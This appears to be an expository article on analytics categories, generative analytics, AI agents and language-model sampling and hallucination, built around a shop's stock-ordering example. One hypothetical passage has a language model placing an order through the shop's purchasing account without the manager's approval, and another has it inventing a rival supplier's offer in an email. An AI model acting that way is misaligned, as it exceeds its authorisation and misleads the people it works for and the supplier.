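# Generative analytics: systems that create new content and act without a human decision on their output

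## The four established kinds of analytics

Analytics is the computation of patterns, forecasts or recommendations from data. A supermarket's weekly sales report is analytics, and so is a bank's estimate of the chance that a borrower will default. Textbooks and software vendors usually divide analytics into four kinds, according to the question each one answers. Descriptive analytics reports what happened, and diagnostic analytics explains why. Predictive analytics estimates what will happen or an unknown value, and prescriptive analytics finds or recommends the best available action. Some authors now propose a further kind, generative analytics, which produces new content and, on the fullest definition, acts on its output without a human decision. How much this addition changes depends on what the other four kinds already do and what role people play in them.

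### From data to effect

Analytics is part of a chain that runs from data through analysis, output, decision and action to an effect. In a shop, for example, the till records each sale, and software analyses the records to produce a number, a chart or a recommendation. Someone reads this output, decides what to do and does it, which determines whether the shelf is full or empty the following week. The four established kinds of analytics differ in their output, but in their textbook form they all leave the decision to a person.

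Definitions of analytics differ on how much of this chain the term covers. *Operational Research* (Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues, 2023), an encyclopedic survey of that field, collects several. The management writer Thomas Davenport says analytics exists to "drive decisions and actions". Power and colleagues later gave it the more modest role of informing and supporting decision-making. Delen and Ram also include implementing the result. The disagreement matters little in practice as long as a person decides whether to act on the output, because it is then clear enough who made the decision.

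Heilig, Stahlbock and Voß (2019), in *From Digitalization to Data-Driven Decision Making in Container Terminals*, insist that someone has to act on the results of analytics, since a dashboard of live data solves no problem in a terminal until someone does something differently because of it. They mention that Hamburg's port authority built a cloud platform to improve traffic flow in the harbour, but the mobile application meant to connect it with firms in the port failed because too few of them used it.

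Different people often handle different steps in a decision. Vesset and Gopal (2018), in *A Call to Rethink Decision Support Software Capabilities*, written for the market-research firm IDC, describe companies in which data engineers collect the data, analysts study it, managers decide and other employees carry out the decision. Nobody sees the whole process, so the company has trouble learning which of its decisions were good.

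### Three kinds, then four

Most analytics methods are older than their division into kinds. In *The Analytics Journey* (December 2010), an article in *Analytics*, the magazine of the operations research society INFORMS, Irv Lustig, Brenda Dietrich, Christer Johnson and Christopher Dziekan presented an IBM view of the field. They named three categories "of increasing complexity and impact": descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. *Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications* (Moesmann and Pedersen, 2024) credits IBM with introducing the term "prescriptive analytics".

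Lustig and colleagues at IBM took their definition of descriptive analytics from Davenport and Jeanne Harris, who in 2007 had defined "business intelligence" as technologies and processes that use data to understand and analyse business performance. They defined predictive analytics as using data and mathematics to uncover models that relate inputs to outcomes, and prescriptive analytics as computing a set of high-value actions or decisions, given objectives, requirements and constraints. The scheme also matched IBM's products, and the article recommends the company's SPSS software for the predictive questions and its ILOG software for the prescriptive ones.

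This scheme had no diagnostic kind, although it included plenty of "why" questions. It put "Why is it happening?" under descriptive analytics, as something a user could find out by drilling down into a report, and "Why did something happen?" under predictive analytics, labelled as root cause analysis. Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, grouped these questions into a separate diagnostic kind. The exact date is a little unclear. *Analytics as a Functional Domain*, an article that Analytics India Magazine republished from the journal *Vikalpa*, credits a 2012 Gartner report with the fourfold list, but researchers more often cite a 2013 Gartner paper by Maoz. Elliott, in *Analytics Moves To The Core*, reported the same four kinds from a 2013 Gartner conference, and by October 2014 Gartner (2014) had listed them in a press release as "Four Types of Analytics Capability".

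Lepenioti and colleagues, as summarised by Petropoulos and colleagues, would keep three kinds of analytics rather than add diagnostic analytics as a fourth. Each kind would cover both "what" and "why", so predictive analytics would cover what will happen and why, and prescriptive analytics would cover what to do and why. This argument has some merit. A manager can ask for the reasons behind a forecast or a recommendation as easily as for the reasons behind last month's sales, so "why" does not define a separate stage very well. Moesmann and Pedersen leave diagnostic analytics out of their diagram for a similar reason. Usage has nevertheless moved towards four kinds, and IBM's current explainer, *What is prescriptive analytics?* by Stryker, lists four.

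### One order, four outputs

A small decision can show what each kind of analytics contributes. A shop holds 90 units of an item at the start of a week and can have more delivered before trading begins. Each unit of demand it can't meet costs it 4, mostly in lost profit, and each unit left over at the end of the week costs it 1. The manager has to decide how many to order.

| Kind | Question | Input | Output | What the manager does next |
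|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What happened? | Till and stock records | 90 units in stock; sales of 120 to 160 in most weeks | Notices that stock is low |
| Diagnostic | Why did it happen? | The same records by day, with deliveries | Sales fell to 95 in one week because the shelf was empty from Thursday | Corrects the record and sees to the late delivery |
| Predictive | What will happen? | The corrected sales history | Demand next week: normal, mean 140, standard deviation 20 | Judges how much stock would be enough |
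| Prescriptive | What should we do? | The forecast, the stock and the two costs | Order 67 units | Accepts the figure or changes it |

The descriptive report shows the manager that 90 units is less than the shop sells in an ordinary week, but it contains no forecast or suggested order. Lustig and colleagues write that descriptive analytics in general depends on people reviewing the data.

One week in the report looks odd, with sales of only 95 units. Finding out why is the task of diagnostic analytics. Aquino and Jonker, in *What is diagnostic analytics?*, list techniques such as data mining, correlation analysis and drilling down into the figures, but here the daily records are enough. Sales stopped on Thursday because a late delivery left the shelf empty, so customers wanted more than the 95 units recorded at the till. If the analyst left that week in the history as a week of low demand,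 the forecast and the next order would both be too low.

The predictive output is a probability distribution. With a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 20, demand should fall between 120 and 160 in about two weeks out of three, and should exceed 180 in about one week out of forty. The forecast implies that the shop, with 90 units in stock, has a more than 99% chance of running out and will be about 50 units short on average. A manager who relied on the forecast alone might well order 50 units, to bring the stock up to the expected 140. In experiments with this kind of problem, people do tend to order too close to expected demand.

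Ordering up to the mean ignores the costs. Running short is four times as expensive per unit as having stock left over, so the shop should hold more than it expects to sell. The newsvendor rule gives the amount. Its name comes from the seller who must choose how many newspapers to buy in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. The problem is old: Petropoulos and colleagues trace it to a banking application by Edgeworth in 1888 and its general inventory form to Arrow and colleagues in 1951, some sixty years before anyone spoke of prescriptive analytics. The rule is

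q* = F⁻¹(cu/(cu + co))

where q* is the best stock level, cu is the cost of each unit short (the underage cost) and co is the cost of each unit left over (the overage cost). F is the cumulative distribution of demand, so that F(q) is the probability that demand will be q or less. F⁻¹ runs the other way, from a probability to a stock level.

The reasoning goes one unit at a time. Suppose the shop already plans to stock q units and considers one more. With probability F(q) nobody wants the extra unit, and it costs co. With probability 1 − F(q) somebody does, and it saves cu. Adding the unit pays as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

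cu × (1 − F(q)) > co × F(q)

This holds as long as F(q) is below cu/(cu + co), so the shop should stop when F(q) reaches that ratio. For goods that come in whole units, *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives the matching rule that q should be the smallest whole number at which F(q) reaches or exceeds the ratio.

In the shop the ratio is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, so the shop wants enough stock to meet all demand in 80% of weeks. The 80% point of a normal distribution is about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 140 + 0.84 × 20, or about 157 units. The unit-by-unit test gives the same answer. A 157th unit has a 21% chance of selling, so it is worth stocking, with an expected saving of 0.85 against an expected cost of 0.79. A 158th is not, because its expected saving is 0.79 and its expected cost is 0.80.

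The target of 157 is a stock level, and the shop already has 90 units, so it orders 157 − 90 = 67. The classic newsvendor model assumes that the seller starts each day with no stock, so subtracting existing stock goes slightly beyond it. This is a base-stock policy, in which the shop chooses a target and orders the difference whenever stock falls below it. Petropoulos and colleagues explain that stock here includes units on their way from the supplier, minus any still owed to customers. If another 20 units were in transit, the right order would be 47.

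A stock of 157 will leave the shop with an average of about 19 unsold units a week and about 2 units short, at an expected cost of 28. Stocking 140 would cost about 40. The forecast is the same in both cases, so the saving comes entirely from taking the two costs into account. If the costs were reversed, at 1 for a unit short and 4 for a unit left over, the same forecast would give a target of about 123 and an order of 33. One forecast can therefore support many recommendations, and moving from prediction to prescription requires somebody to say what the outcomes are worth.

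Most prescriptive problems can't be solved with a formula this short. Moesmann and Pedersen surveyed 104 applications, in fields from healthcare to manufacturing. The most common design, used in 37 of them, paired a machine-learning forecast with a mathematical optimiser that searches for the best plan. The shop combines the same two steps on a smaller scale.

The recommendation then goes to the manager. *A generic framework for decision support in retail inventory management* (2022) describes a typical arrangement, in which the software displays its recommended orders, the user makes the final selection, and the software checks any changed order for feasibility. The manager may accept the recommended 67. If the supplier sells only in cases of 12, she has to choose between 60 and 72, and 72 is slightly cheaper on average. If she knows that a street festival will bring in extra customers,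 and expects mean demand of 180 with the same spread, the target becomes 197 and the order 107. The original recommendation could not reflect the festival because it was not in the sales history.

Managers' changes to a system's recommendations can raise or lower profit. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) cites work by Van Donselaar and colleagues, who found that store managers often modify the orders an automated system recommends. It also cites a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which a merchant's changes lowered profit overall but raised it for growing products with little sales history.

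### The ladder as a teaching device

Diagrams of the four kinds usually show them as a ladder or a rising curve, with descriptive analytics at the bottom and prescriptive at the top. *Foundations and Scoping of Data Science* (2023) gives the usual two axes, complexity and value, which both increase toward the top. Elliott reported that at the 2013 conference Gartner urged companies to move up the ladder, since only 13% made extensive use of predictive methods and many reports went unread.

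The ladder is a good way to teach the differences, and it reflects a real dependence. The newsvendor rule needs a forecast, and the forecast needs a sales history that somebody has checked. But this dependence within one calculation doesn't mean that a whole firm must master the kinds in order. Vesset and Gopal object to the idea that a company can benefit from prescriptive analytics only after adopting everything below it. They replace the ladder with a loop of seven activities (detect, describe, diagnose, predict, prescribe, decide and act) and argue that a firm can improve any of them straight away. Even Lustig and colleagues, whose IBM article ranked the kinds by complexity, advised organisations to start advanced methods earlier. They saw many wait until their data warehouses were complete, and argued against this because building a model shows which data a firm needs.

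The ranking by difficulty is also approximate. Once the shop has its forecast, the prescriptive step takes one line of arithmetic, whereas working out why sales fell in a given month may take weeks and produce only a guess. Companies in retail and energy trading told Moesmann and Pedersen that they obviously estimate demand before they plan stock or place bids. Many had been doing prescriptive analytics without knowing the term.

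The position of a kind of analytics on the ladder also doesn't determine who acts on its output. In 2010, Lustig and colleagues described predictive models that flagged insurance claims for investigation and supported offers to departing customers in real time. They considered optimisation too slow for high-volume transactions. On their account, automatic action suited prediction better than prescription.

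### The same order, placed by a language model

Suppose the shop connects its ordering software to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text. The model receives the recommendation to order 67 units and the supplier's details. It writes and sends an email asking for delivery before Monday, then places the order through the shop's purchasing account, which the manager learns only when the invoice arrives.

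The arithmetic and the resulting number, 67, are the same as before. The email is new, because the newsvendor rule produces only a quantity. The order also now reaches the supplier without the manager's approval. Either change could occur without the other. The model could write the email and leave it in a drafts folder until the manager sent it, and an ordering program with no language model could send the number 67 to the supplier every Sunday night without the manager's approval.

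## How the literature defines generative analytics

When the language model took over the shop's order, it wrote an email that the ordering software could not have written, and it bought stock that nobody had approved. Most authors who propose a new category for such systems define it by one of these changes and say little about the other. The term "generative analytics" also has at least two meanings in current use, and several rival terms partly overlap with it.

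### Downes's six kinds

Stephen Downes (2021), in *Applications of Analytics*, added two kinds of analytics to the established four: generative analytics, which makes something new, and deontic analytics, which works out what should happen. He was lecturing in an open online course on the ethics of learning analytics, the analysis of data about students and their studies.

*AI Applications* (Downes, 2025) includes a chart of the six kinds of analytics, with a question or task for each and a list of uses in education.

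| Kind | Question or task | Applications on the chart include |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What happened? | Tracking, systems analysis, institutional compliance, student profiles, dashboards |
| Diagnostic | What kind of thing happened? | Transcription, access control, spam and plagiarism detection, proctoring, sentiment analysis, automated grading |
| Predictive | What will happen? | Resource planning, identifying students at risk of failing, academic advising, student recruitment |
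| Prescriptive | How do we make it happen? | Learning recommendations, adaptive learning, placement matching, hiring, pricing |
| Generative | Make something new | Chatbots, AI-generated content, automatically generated animation, coaching, artificial teachers |
| Deontic | What should happen? | Working out community standards, deciding what is fair, encouraging good conduct, revising laws, moderating online discussion, comforting people in distress |

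Downes treats diagnosis as classification rather than explanation. In the shop, the usual diagnostic question was why sales fell to 95 in one week. In Downes's version, the task is to say whether it was a week of low demand or a week with an empty shelf. Spam detection and automated grading appear in that row because they are also classification tasks.

In *AI Applications*, the talk that accompanied the chart, Downes said he sorts systems by use because the usual technical distinctions, such as supervised against unsupervised learning or regression against clustering, do not explain why an organisation would want a system. He also thought that writing on AI ethics dwelt on risks, and he wanted a list of the benefits. *Training and Educational Data Analytics* (Downes, 2025) accordingly puts the chart under "Outcomes" and lists methods, including clustering, prediction and text mining, in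 a separate table.

Sorting analytics by use allows two kinds to share a mechanism. The same language model could produce a forecast of 140 units and an email to the supplier, and the two outputs would still belong to different kinds. In the talk, Downes explained that in a predictive system, an algorithm processes historical data to produce a model, which returns a result when someone gives it new data. He then described generative analytics as the same sequence, ending in a picture of a cat instead of a prediction. His technical account is very compressed, but it shows that he distinguishes the two kinds by their results.

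Downes also uses "analytics" more broadly than businesses do, treating it as interchangeable with "AI". In *Artificial Intelligence*, where he comments on a teacher's post about generative AI, he calls his two additions "generative, and deontic AI". His generative category therefore includes chatbots that have never processed business data. Readers who expect generative analytics to be a branch of data analysis will find the category much too broad, and those who already use the term "generative AI" may wonder why a new one is needed.

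It mostly adds a place in a sequence. In *OEB Workshop*, slides for a session at an education conference in Berlin, Downes (2022) noted that each question can build on the answers to earlier ones. The shop's email did this by including the prescriptive figure of 67. But generative analytics doesn't have to build on the other four kinds in the way that the newsvendor rule builds on a forecast. An automatically generated animation, for example, needs no diagnosis or forecast.

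### Robotics and the boundary of the generative kind

What counts as generative analytics has changed. Downes (2021), in *All Applications of Analytics*, a page on the course website, listed robotics first among the generative applications, followed by chatbots, AI-generated content, animation, coaching, artificial teachers and content curation. Downes invited readers to submit examples, which may explain some odd entries elsewhere on the page, such as a public library's list of new mystery novels.

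By November 2022, Downes no longer listed robotics. The chart in his Berlin slides has only the five generative applications in the table above, and the October 2025 chart repeats them. All five produce words, images or conversation, whereas a robot that packs boxes performs a physical action.

The definition on the 2025 slides fits the shorter list. It requires a generative system to "generate original content" from what it has found in existing data, taking into account what future data are expected or required to look like. The first half resembles the standard account of a generative model, which learns patterns from examples and produces new items that follow them. The second half allows for a specification, such as a requirement that an email mention 67 units and a Monday delivery. The definition doesn't cover what happens to the content afterwards, so the email can meet it whether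 it stays in a drafts folder or reaches the supplier.

The 2022 slides contain a faint trace of a wider idea. One list gives the generative task as "Make something new happen?", while the chart a few slides later has "Make something new?" The longer wording would have suited robotics better, because a robot's output is an action rather than a text. But one word in a set of workshop slides is weak evidence. Downes did not explain there why he removed robotics, and he may simply have thought it marginal to education.

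Adding the further condition that a generative system acts without a human decision would cut across Downes's categories:

- A spam filter moves a message to the junk folder without asking anyone, and an access-control system refuses a login in the same way. Both are diagnostic on his chart.
- AI-generated lesson materials may wait for a teacher to read and release them. They are generative, although a person still decides.
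- An artificial teacher's reply usually reaches the student as soon as the system has produced it. Here producing the content and acting on the student are practically the same event.

Creating new content doesn't separate the categories perfectly either. The chart lists transcription as diagnostic, and the 2021 page did the same for content summarisation, yet both produce new text. Content curation, which selects from existing material, was on the generative list. Classifying transcription and summarisation as diagnostic is defensible because their purpose is to help people find out what is in a recording or document, but purpose explains the placement of curation less well. The chart is best read as a catalogue of purposes with some imprecise boundaries, and Downes presented it as a way to see what AI is good for.

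### Deontic analytics

Prescriptive analytics needs somebody to supply an aim. In the shop, this meant putting a cost on each unit short and each unit left over. Deontic analytics would help to set those costs. The 2025 slides describe deontic analytics as examining expressions of sentiments, needs and desires to determine which outcome would be best.

Suppose the item is infant formula. The cost of 4 for each unit short covers mainly lost profit, and families who find the shelf empty might think that figure far too low. A deontic system could analyse their complaints and messages and conclude that a missing unit should count for 9. The critical ratio would then rise from 0.8 to 0.9, the target stock from 157 to 166, and the order from 67 to 76. The forecast and the ordering formula would stay the same, and the only change would be a computer's judgement about what matters.

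Downes described three ways AI could find out what ought to happen. One is to collect an enormous record of human interaction in a society, such as every conversation on social media, and look for signs of what people consider good or bad. A model built from this record could then answer new ethical questions as that society, or some part of it, would. Downes thinks that polls, surveys and votes are too imprecise for this and that no person could read so much material.

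Such a model estimates what people approve of, and people have approved of terrible things. More data improves the estimate but doesn't close the gap between what people approve of and what is right. The sample would also be skewed, because people who post often on social media would count for more than people who seldom post.

Another approach is to use AI as a research instrument and leave the judging to people. Downes gave the example of a Reddit forum where users describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. He believes some of the posts are now computer-generated to collect the responses. He noticed that respondents rarely disagreed widely and mostly shared his own intuitions. This is one reader's impression of a self-selected audience, and he acknowledged that whom the forum represents would need discussion.

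He considers the remaining approach already common. People write down principles or values, and software adds them to a language model's input alongside the question so that the model applies them. People have then settled, at least in outline, what ought to be, and the model interprets it. The principles can also govern the model's own behaviour.

Downes's wider views on ethics make this last approach awkward for him. In *Ethics, Analytics and the Duty of Care*, Downes (2023) argues that ethics rests on perception and feeling, which people develop through experience, and that rules and principles miss the particulars of a situation. He also holds that people do not agree on what is good. In the 2025 talk he went further, saying that his own analysis had shown that people do not share one set of values. If he is right, a deontic system can report what a certain group considers right, but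 somebody must still choose which group's data to use, and that choice requires the ethical judgement that the system was supposed to supply.

Downes nevertheless expects deontic analytics to arrive and thinks people will need it. In the same talk, he pointed out that judges, a privileged group, currently decide what community standards are. He also suggested that AI might decide some court cases to reduce the backlog, with a right of appeal to a human judge. The system's ruling would then take effect unless somebody appealed, so a deontic system, like a spam filter, can act without prior approval.

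In a much more modest early example, the education writer Philippa Hardman described using AI to play business leaders and learners so that a course designer could question them at length. Downes called this a first indication of how deontic analytics might come about, and added that stakeholder feedback isn't the same as ethics.

### Generative AI as a tool for the existing kinds

IBM and *MIT Sloan Management Review* have presented generative AI as a technique that serves all four established kinds of analytics, which removes the need for a fifth. In the shop, a language model could write the weekly sales report in plain English, suggest that the unusual week had a delivery problem, write the code for a forecast, and explain to the manager why the recommended order is 67 when 50 would meet expected demand. The report would still be descriptive and the recommendation prescriptive, because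 on this view the kind of analytics depends on the question, not on how the answer is produced.

That is persuasive for content about the data. It is less persuasive for the email to the supplier, which is meant to get a delivery before Monday and doesn't report, explain, predict or recommend anything to the manager. Advertisements, lesson animations and computer code are similar, because someone wants to use the content itself. These examples best justify Downes's category.

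Software firms and consultants use "generative analytics" to mean asking a chatbot about business data, which is much closer to the tool view. *Day 5 — Generative Analytics (2025)*, a practitioner's blog post, defines it as a combination of four technologies. A language model handles questions and writes narratives. A knowledge graph records how things such as products, regions and customer groups relate to each other. A vector database stores items as lists of numbers so that software can find similar ones, and ordinary business-intelligence software connects the user to the rest. The post's example is a retailer that feeds in sales, customer reviews, app logs and supply-chain alerts. Users can ask the system follow-up questions, and it suggests others they hadn't considered.

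*In-Ear Insights Limitations of Generative Analytics*, a podcast episode from the consultancy Trust Insights, uses the term in the same way. One speaker worries about a business with no analyst that gives its data to a language model, asks what the data means and has no way to notice a wrong answer. Christopher Penn replies that language models by themselves can't do mathematics. That is out of date, but the business would still need a way to check the answers, because a model that calculates perfectly could still treat the week with the empty shelf as a week of low demand if nobody told it about the late delivery.

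In this commercial sense, the system creates text in reply to a person's question and usually takes no other action. The person reads the reply and decides what to do. "Generative analytics" can therefore refer to a chatbot that leaves every decision to a manager or, on the fullest definition, to a system that decides in her place.

### Automation as the added kind

Other authors extend the four kinds by asking who carries out the result. Thomas Davenport has used "automated analytics" for analysis that an organisation builds into a process, so that the result takes effect without a person reading it first. The program that sends the number 67 to the supplier every Sunday night is an example. It creates no content beyond the number, and firms had such systems long before language models.

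In *Generative AI*, Schmarzo assigns creation and action to successive stages. The first, generative AI, produces novel content. The next, autonomous analytics, can "learn, adapt, and act with minimal human intervention" as it interacts with its environment. Schmarzo calls this later stage the "real revolution" and, in the article's subtitle, describes generative AI as a precursor.

Schmarzo's category is narrower than Davenport's in one respect, because it requires learning. The Sunday program would follow the same rule even after a hundred bad results, so it is automated but not autonomous. An autonomous version would detect that stock kept running out during festivals and change its forecast. The word "minimal" also allows some human involvement, so Schmarzo's category would include a system that orders up to 100 units by itself and refers larger orders to the manager.

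Generative AI may not have to come first. An ordering program can learn from its results and act on them without generating text. But language models make some actions much easier to automate, especially writing to people and operating software designed for people, and "precursor" fairly describes that practical role.

In a June 2025 press release, Gartner also described a shift from analytics tools that help people decide to "perceptive" analytics, which adapts to its circumstances and can make some decisions autonomously. Gartner predicted that by 2027 generative AI would adapt 75% of new analytics content to the context of particular applications, and that autonomous analytics platforms would fully manage and execute 20% of business processes.

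The 75% forecast is about content and the 20% forecast is about action, so either could come true without the other. Neither forecast's deadline has passed. The spread of AI agents since mid-2025 makes the direction plausible but doesn't establish the percentages, and the 20% would be hard to verify even at the end of 2027. Verifying it would require defining what counts as one business process and knowing how many processes already ran without human decisions, as payroll systems and reordering programs have for decades.

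### Dividing AI instead of analytics

Other authors classify AI instead of analytics. In *No AI Without PI!*, Wil van der Aalst (2025) discusses generative, predictive and prescriptive AI in business processes. Van der Aalst is a founder of process mining, which uses the time-stamped records in an organisation's software to reconstruct how work flows through it. He argues that all three types of AI need this information to help improve a process. As in Downes's scheme, the generative type is listed alongside prediction and prescription, while process mining covers most of the descriptive and diagnostic work.

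Davenport and Peter High (2024) distinguish only two types of AI in *How Gen AI and Analytical AI Differ*. Analytical AI covers machine learning that predicts or recommends, mostly from structured data such as tables of numbers. Generative AI produces new content, mostly text, images and other unstructured material. The distinction is meant to help managers choose a tool. They would want analytical AI for the shop's stock problem, because the answer is a quantity and the evidence is a sales history, and generative AI for the supplier's email.

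Both divisions leave out who acts, which is central to the literature on AI agents. An AI agent pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, carrying them out through software tools and reading the results. In *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, Ranjan Sapkota, Konstantinos Roumeliotis and Manoj Karkee (2025) distinguish generative AI, which responds to a prompt with content, from agents, which use tools to complete tasks. They reserve "agentic AI" for several agents that divide up a goal and coordinate their work, but many other authors also use the term for a single agent.

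This vocabulary separates the two changes in the shop more clearly than the analytics schemes do. Drafting the email is generative, while sending it and placing the order through the purchasing account are an agent's work. The separation is incomplete because an agent may ask the manager before each purchase. Using tools and acting without approval often go together, but a firm can have either without the other.

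### The schemes compared

The table applies each scheme to the shop's language model.

| Scheme | Categories | Dividing line | The email and the unapproved order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downes | The four kinds plus generative and deontic | The question answered; for the generative kind, the output | The email is generative; the missing approval makes no difference |
| IBM and *MIT Sloan Management Review* | The four kinds, with generative AI as a tool | The question answered, with technique kept separate | The recommendation stays prescriptive; a new technique produced the email |
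| Commercial use, as in *Day 5 — Generative Analytics* | Generative analytics as a type of product | The technique | Neither is typical; a conversation about last week's sales would be |
| Davenport | Adds automated analytics | Who acts | The order is automated |
| Schmarzo | Generative AI, then autonomous analytics | Who acts, and whether the system learns | The order qualifies if the system also learns from its results |
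| Gartner (2025) | Perceptive analytics | Who acts, and how far the system adapts | The order fits better than the email |
| Van der Aalst | Generative, predictive and prescriptive AI | The output | The email is generative and the figure of 67 prescriptive |
| Davenport and High | Analytical and generative AI | The technique and the output | The email is generative and the figure of 67 analytical |
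| Sapkota and colleagues | Generative AI, AI agents and agentic AI | Who acts, and how many agents work together | The email is generative; an agent sent it and placed the order |

Few writers besides Downes seem to use "generative analytics" in his sense. Even in his own field, the Commonwealth of Learning's *Uses of Learning Analytics*, a teaching unit for educators, lists "applied" rather than "generative" as the fifth use, after descriptive, diagnostic, predictive and prescriptive. Downes remarked in 2025 that generative applications were by then "all over the place". The technology had indeed spread, but under the name "generative AI", and the term "generative analytics" is used mostly by firms that sell chatbots for business data.

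## How generating content differs from predicting and optimising

The shop's forecast, its order and its email to the supplier come from three different computations. The forecast estimates how likely each level of demand is. The order is the action with the lowest expected cost. The email is one message sampled from an enormous number of possibilities. The difference matters most when someone has to check the result. A manager can compare the forecast with next week's sales and check the order against a formula, but has no formula for the right email.

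### Three computations

Predicting means estimating p(y|x), the probability of an outcome y given the known facts x. In the shop, x is the corrected sales history, y is next week's demand, and the estimated distribution is the forecast.

Optimising takes that distribution and adds a cost for every combination of action and outcome:

a* = the action a that minimises Σ p(y|x) × cost(a, y)

The software works out the cost of each possible stock level under every level of demand, weights each cost by the probability of that demand and adds up the results. It then chooses the stock level with the lowest total. The newsvendor rule gives the same answer, 157 units, with less calculation.

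Generating means drawing an item from a learned distribution, written x ~ p(x), where x now stands for the whole item, such as an email or a picture. A prompt narrows the distribution to p(x | prompt). *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) uses pictures of horses to explain why the task needs a distribution. Pictures of a horse vary widely and can be more or less realistic, but none is the best. Training therefore fits a distribution that gives realistic pictures a high probability, and the program samples from it.

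*Generative AI* (Feuerriegel, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same contrast in older statistical terms. Discriminative modelling learns the boundaries between classes, while generative modelling learns how the data are distributed. A discriminative model could determine from a week's records whether the shop's shelf had been empty. A generative model could also create artificial records of a week with an empty shelf, which would be useful for testing the ordering software.

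By this definition the demand forecast is a generative model too. The shop could draw 131, 158 and 122 from it as the demand in three imaginary weeks, and analysts have simulated demand this way for decades. Nobody would call those numbers content, so sampling alone doesn't explain how the email differs. The kind of item the model samples also matters.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

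p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This equation holds for any distribution over texts. The hard part is estimating the factors on the right.

The crudest method of generating text is to count short sequences of words, which Van der Aalst imagines doing with the Harry Potter novels. If "turned on his" occurred 100 times and "turned on his heel" 20 times, the estimated probability of "heel" after those three words would be 0.2. A program can use such probabilities to pick the next word at random, then move along one word and repeat.

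Counting fails when the next word depends on a word further back than the model counts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". A model that uses only the last two words has the same input, "out of", in both cases, so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Modern language models avoid this by computing each probability from all the preceding text that fits in their input.

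Suppose the shop's email so far reads "Please deliver the 67 units before". The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours high scores. With only three candidate tokens, the calculation looks like this:

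| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| trading | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| noon | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores before this calculation, which widens the gaps.

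The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.81, the program chooses "trading" at temperature 1, because that token covers the range from 0.67 to 0.91. At temperature 0.5, the same number gives "Monday". The program adds the chosen token to the text and computes new scores, so "trading" might lead to "begins on Monday". It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end.

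"Monday" and "trading" both lead to a good email. "Noon" is grammatical, but the supplier would have to guess which day the shop meant. At temperature 1 the model samples "noon" about one time in eleven, and the sampling step does not mark it as a mistake.

The wording of a whole message almost never repeats. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.67 at each of 50 steps, a message made entirely of those tokens would come up about twice in a billion attempts. At 0.87, it would come up about once in a thousand. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, so the program takes the most likely token every time. It still doesn't search for the best message, and the tokens it picks may not form the most likely message either.

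Many image generators are diffusion models. Lu explains that these models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps until a picture appears. They refine the whole picture at each step, whereas a typical language model adds to the end of a text. Both kinds of model build their output gradually and produce one of many acceptable results.

### The size of the output space

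An order quantity between 0 and 500 has 501 possible values. A message of 50 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has 50,000⁵⁰, or about 10²³⁵. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each step, there would still be about 10¹⁵ messages. A person reading one per second would need about 36 million years to read them all.

The manager can therefore examine every order the software might place before she switches it on. She can calculate the expected cost of each of the 501 quantities, decide that anything above 200 must be a mistake and have the software block it. She can't examine every email the software might write, so the best she can do in advance is test a sample and write rules, such as requiring every email to contain the right quantity and delivery day.

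Open-ended output is hard to verify because the set of possible outputs is huge and there is no quick, complete test for each one. When such a test exists, even a huge set is manageable. For example, a shop that orders 200 different products, each in quantities from 0 to 500, has about 10⁵⁴⁰ possible orders, which is far more than the number of 50-token emails and too many to list. But the software can calculate the expected cost of any order and check it against the budget and the storage space. There is no such formula for the email, because a good message depends on tone, tact, accuracy and what the supplier already knows, and two very different messages can be equally good.

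### Errors that read well

The size of a forecast error is usually easy to measure. If the shop expects demand of 140 units and customers want 118, the till records show by the end of the week that the forecast was 22 too high. Over a year, the analyst can see whether the errors are growing.

Now suppose the email mentions that a rival supplier has offered a lower price. The model made this up. The sentence is polite and plausible, and the email passes the rules about quantity and delivery day. It might get the shop a discount. The sales figures will never show the mistake, and the manager will learn of it only if she reads the email closely or the supplier asks who made the offer.

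Researchers call plausible falsehoods of this kind hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to match the distribution of text will produce some of them even if its training text contains no errors. Their proof connects generation to a simpler task, deciding whether a given text is valid. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if a text counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

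generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are at that threshold. The 2 reflects the make-up of the test. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the items, but a model that wrongly passes an error generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much.

The last two terms are often small. A person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates, so errors far outnumber valid answers, and standard training on text tends to keep δ low. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will then state false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

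The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. They point out that a system could answer from a database and a calculator and otherwise say "I don't know". They blame the persistence of hallucinations partly on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, which reward developers for building models that guess. The shop could similarly reduce the risk by giving the model the facts it may use and instructing it to add no others, but somebody would still need to check that it had complied.

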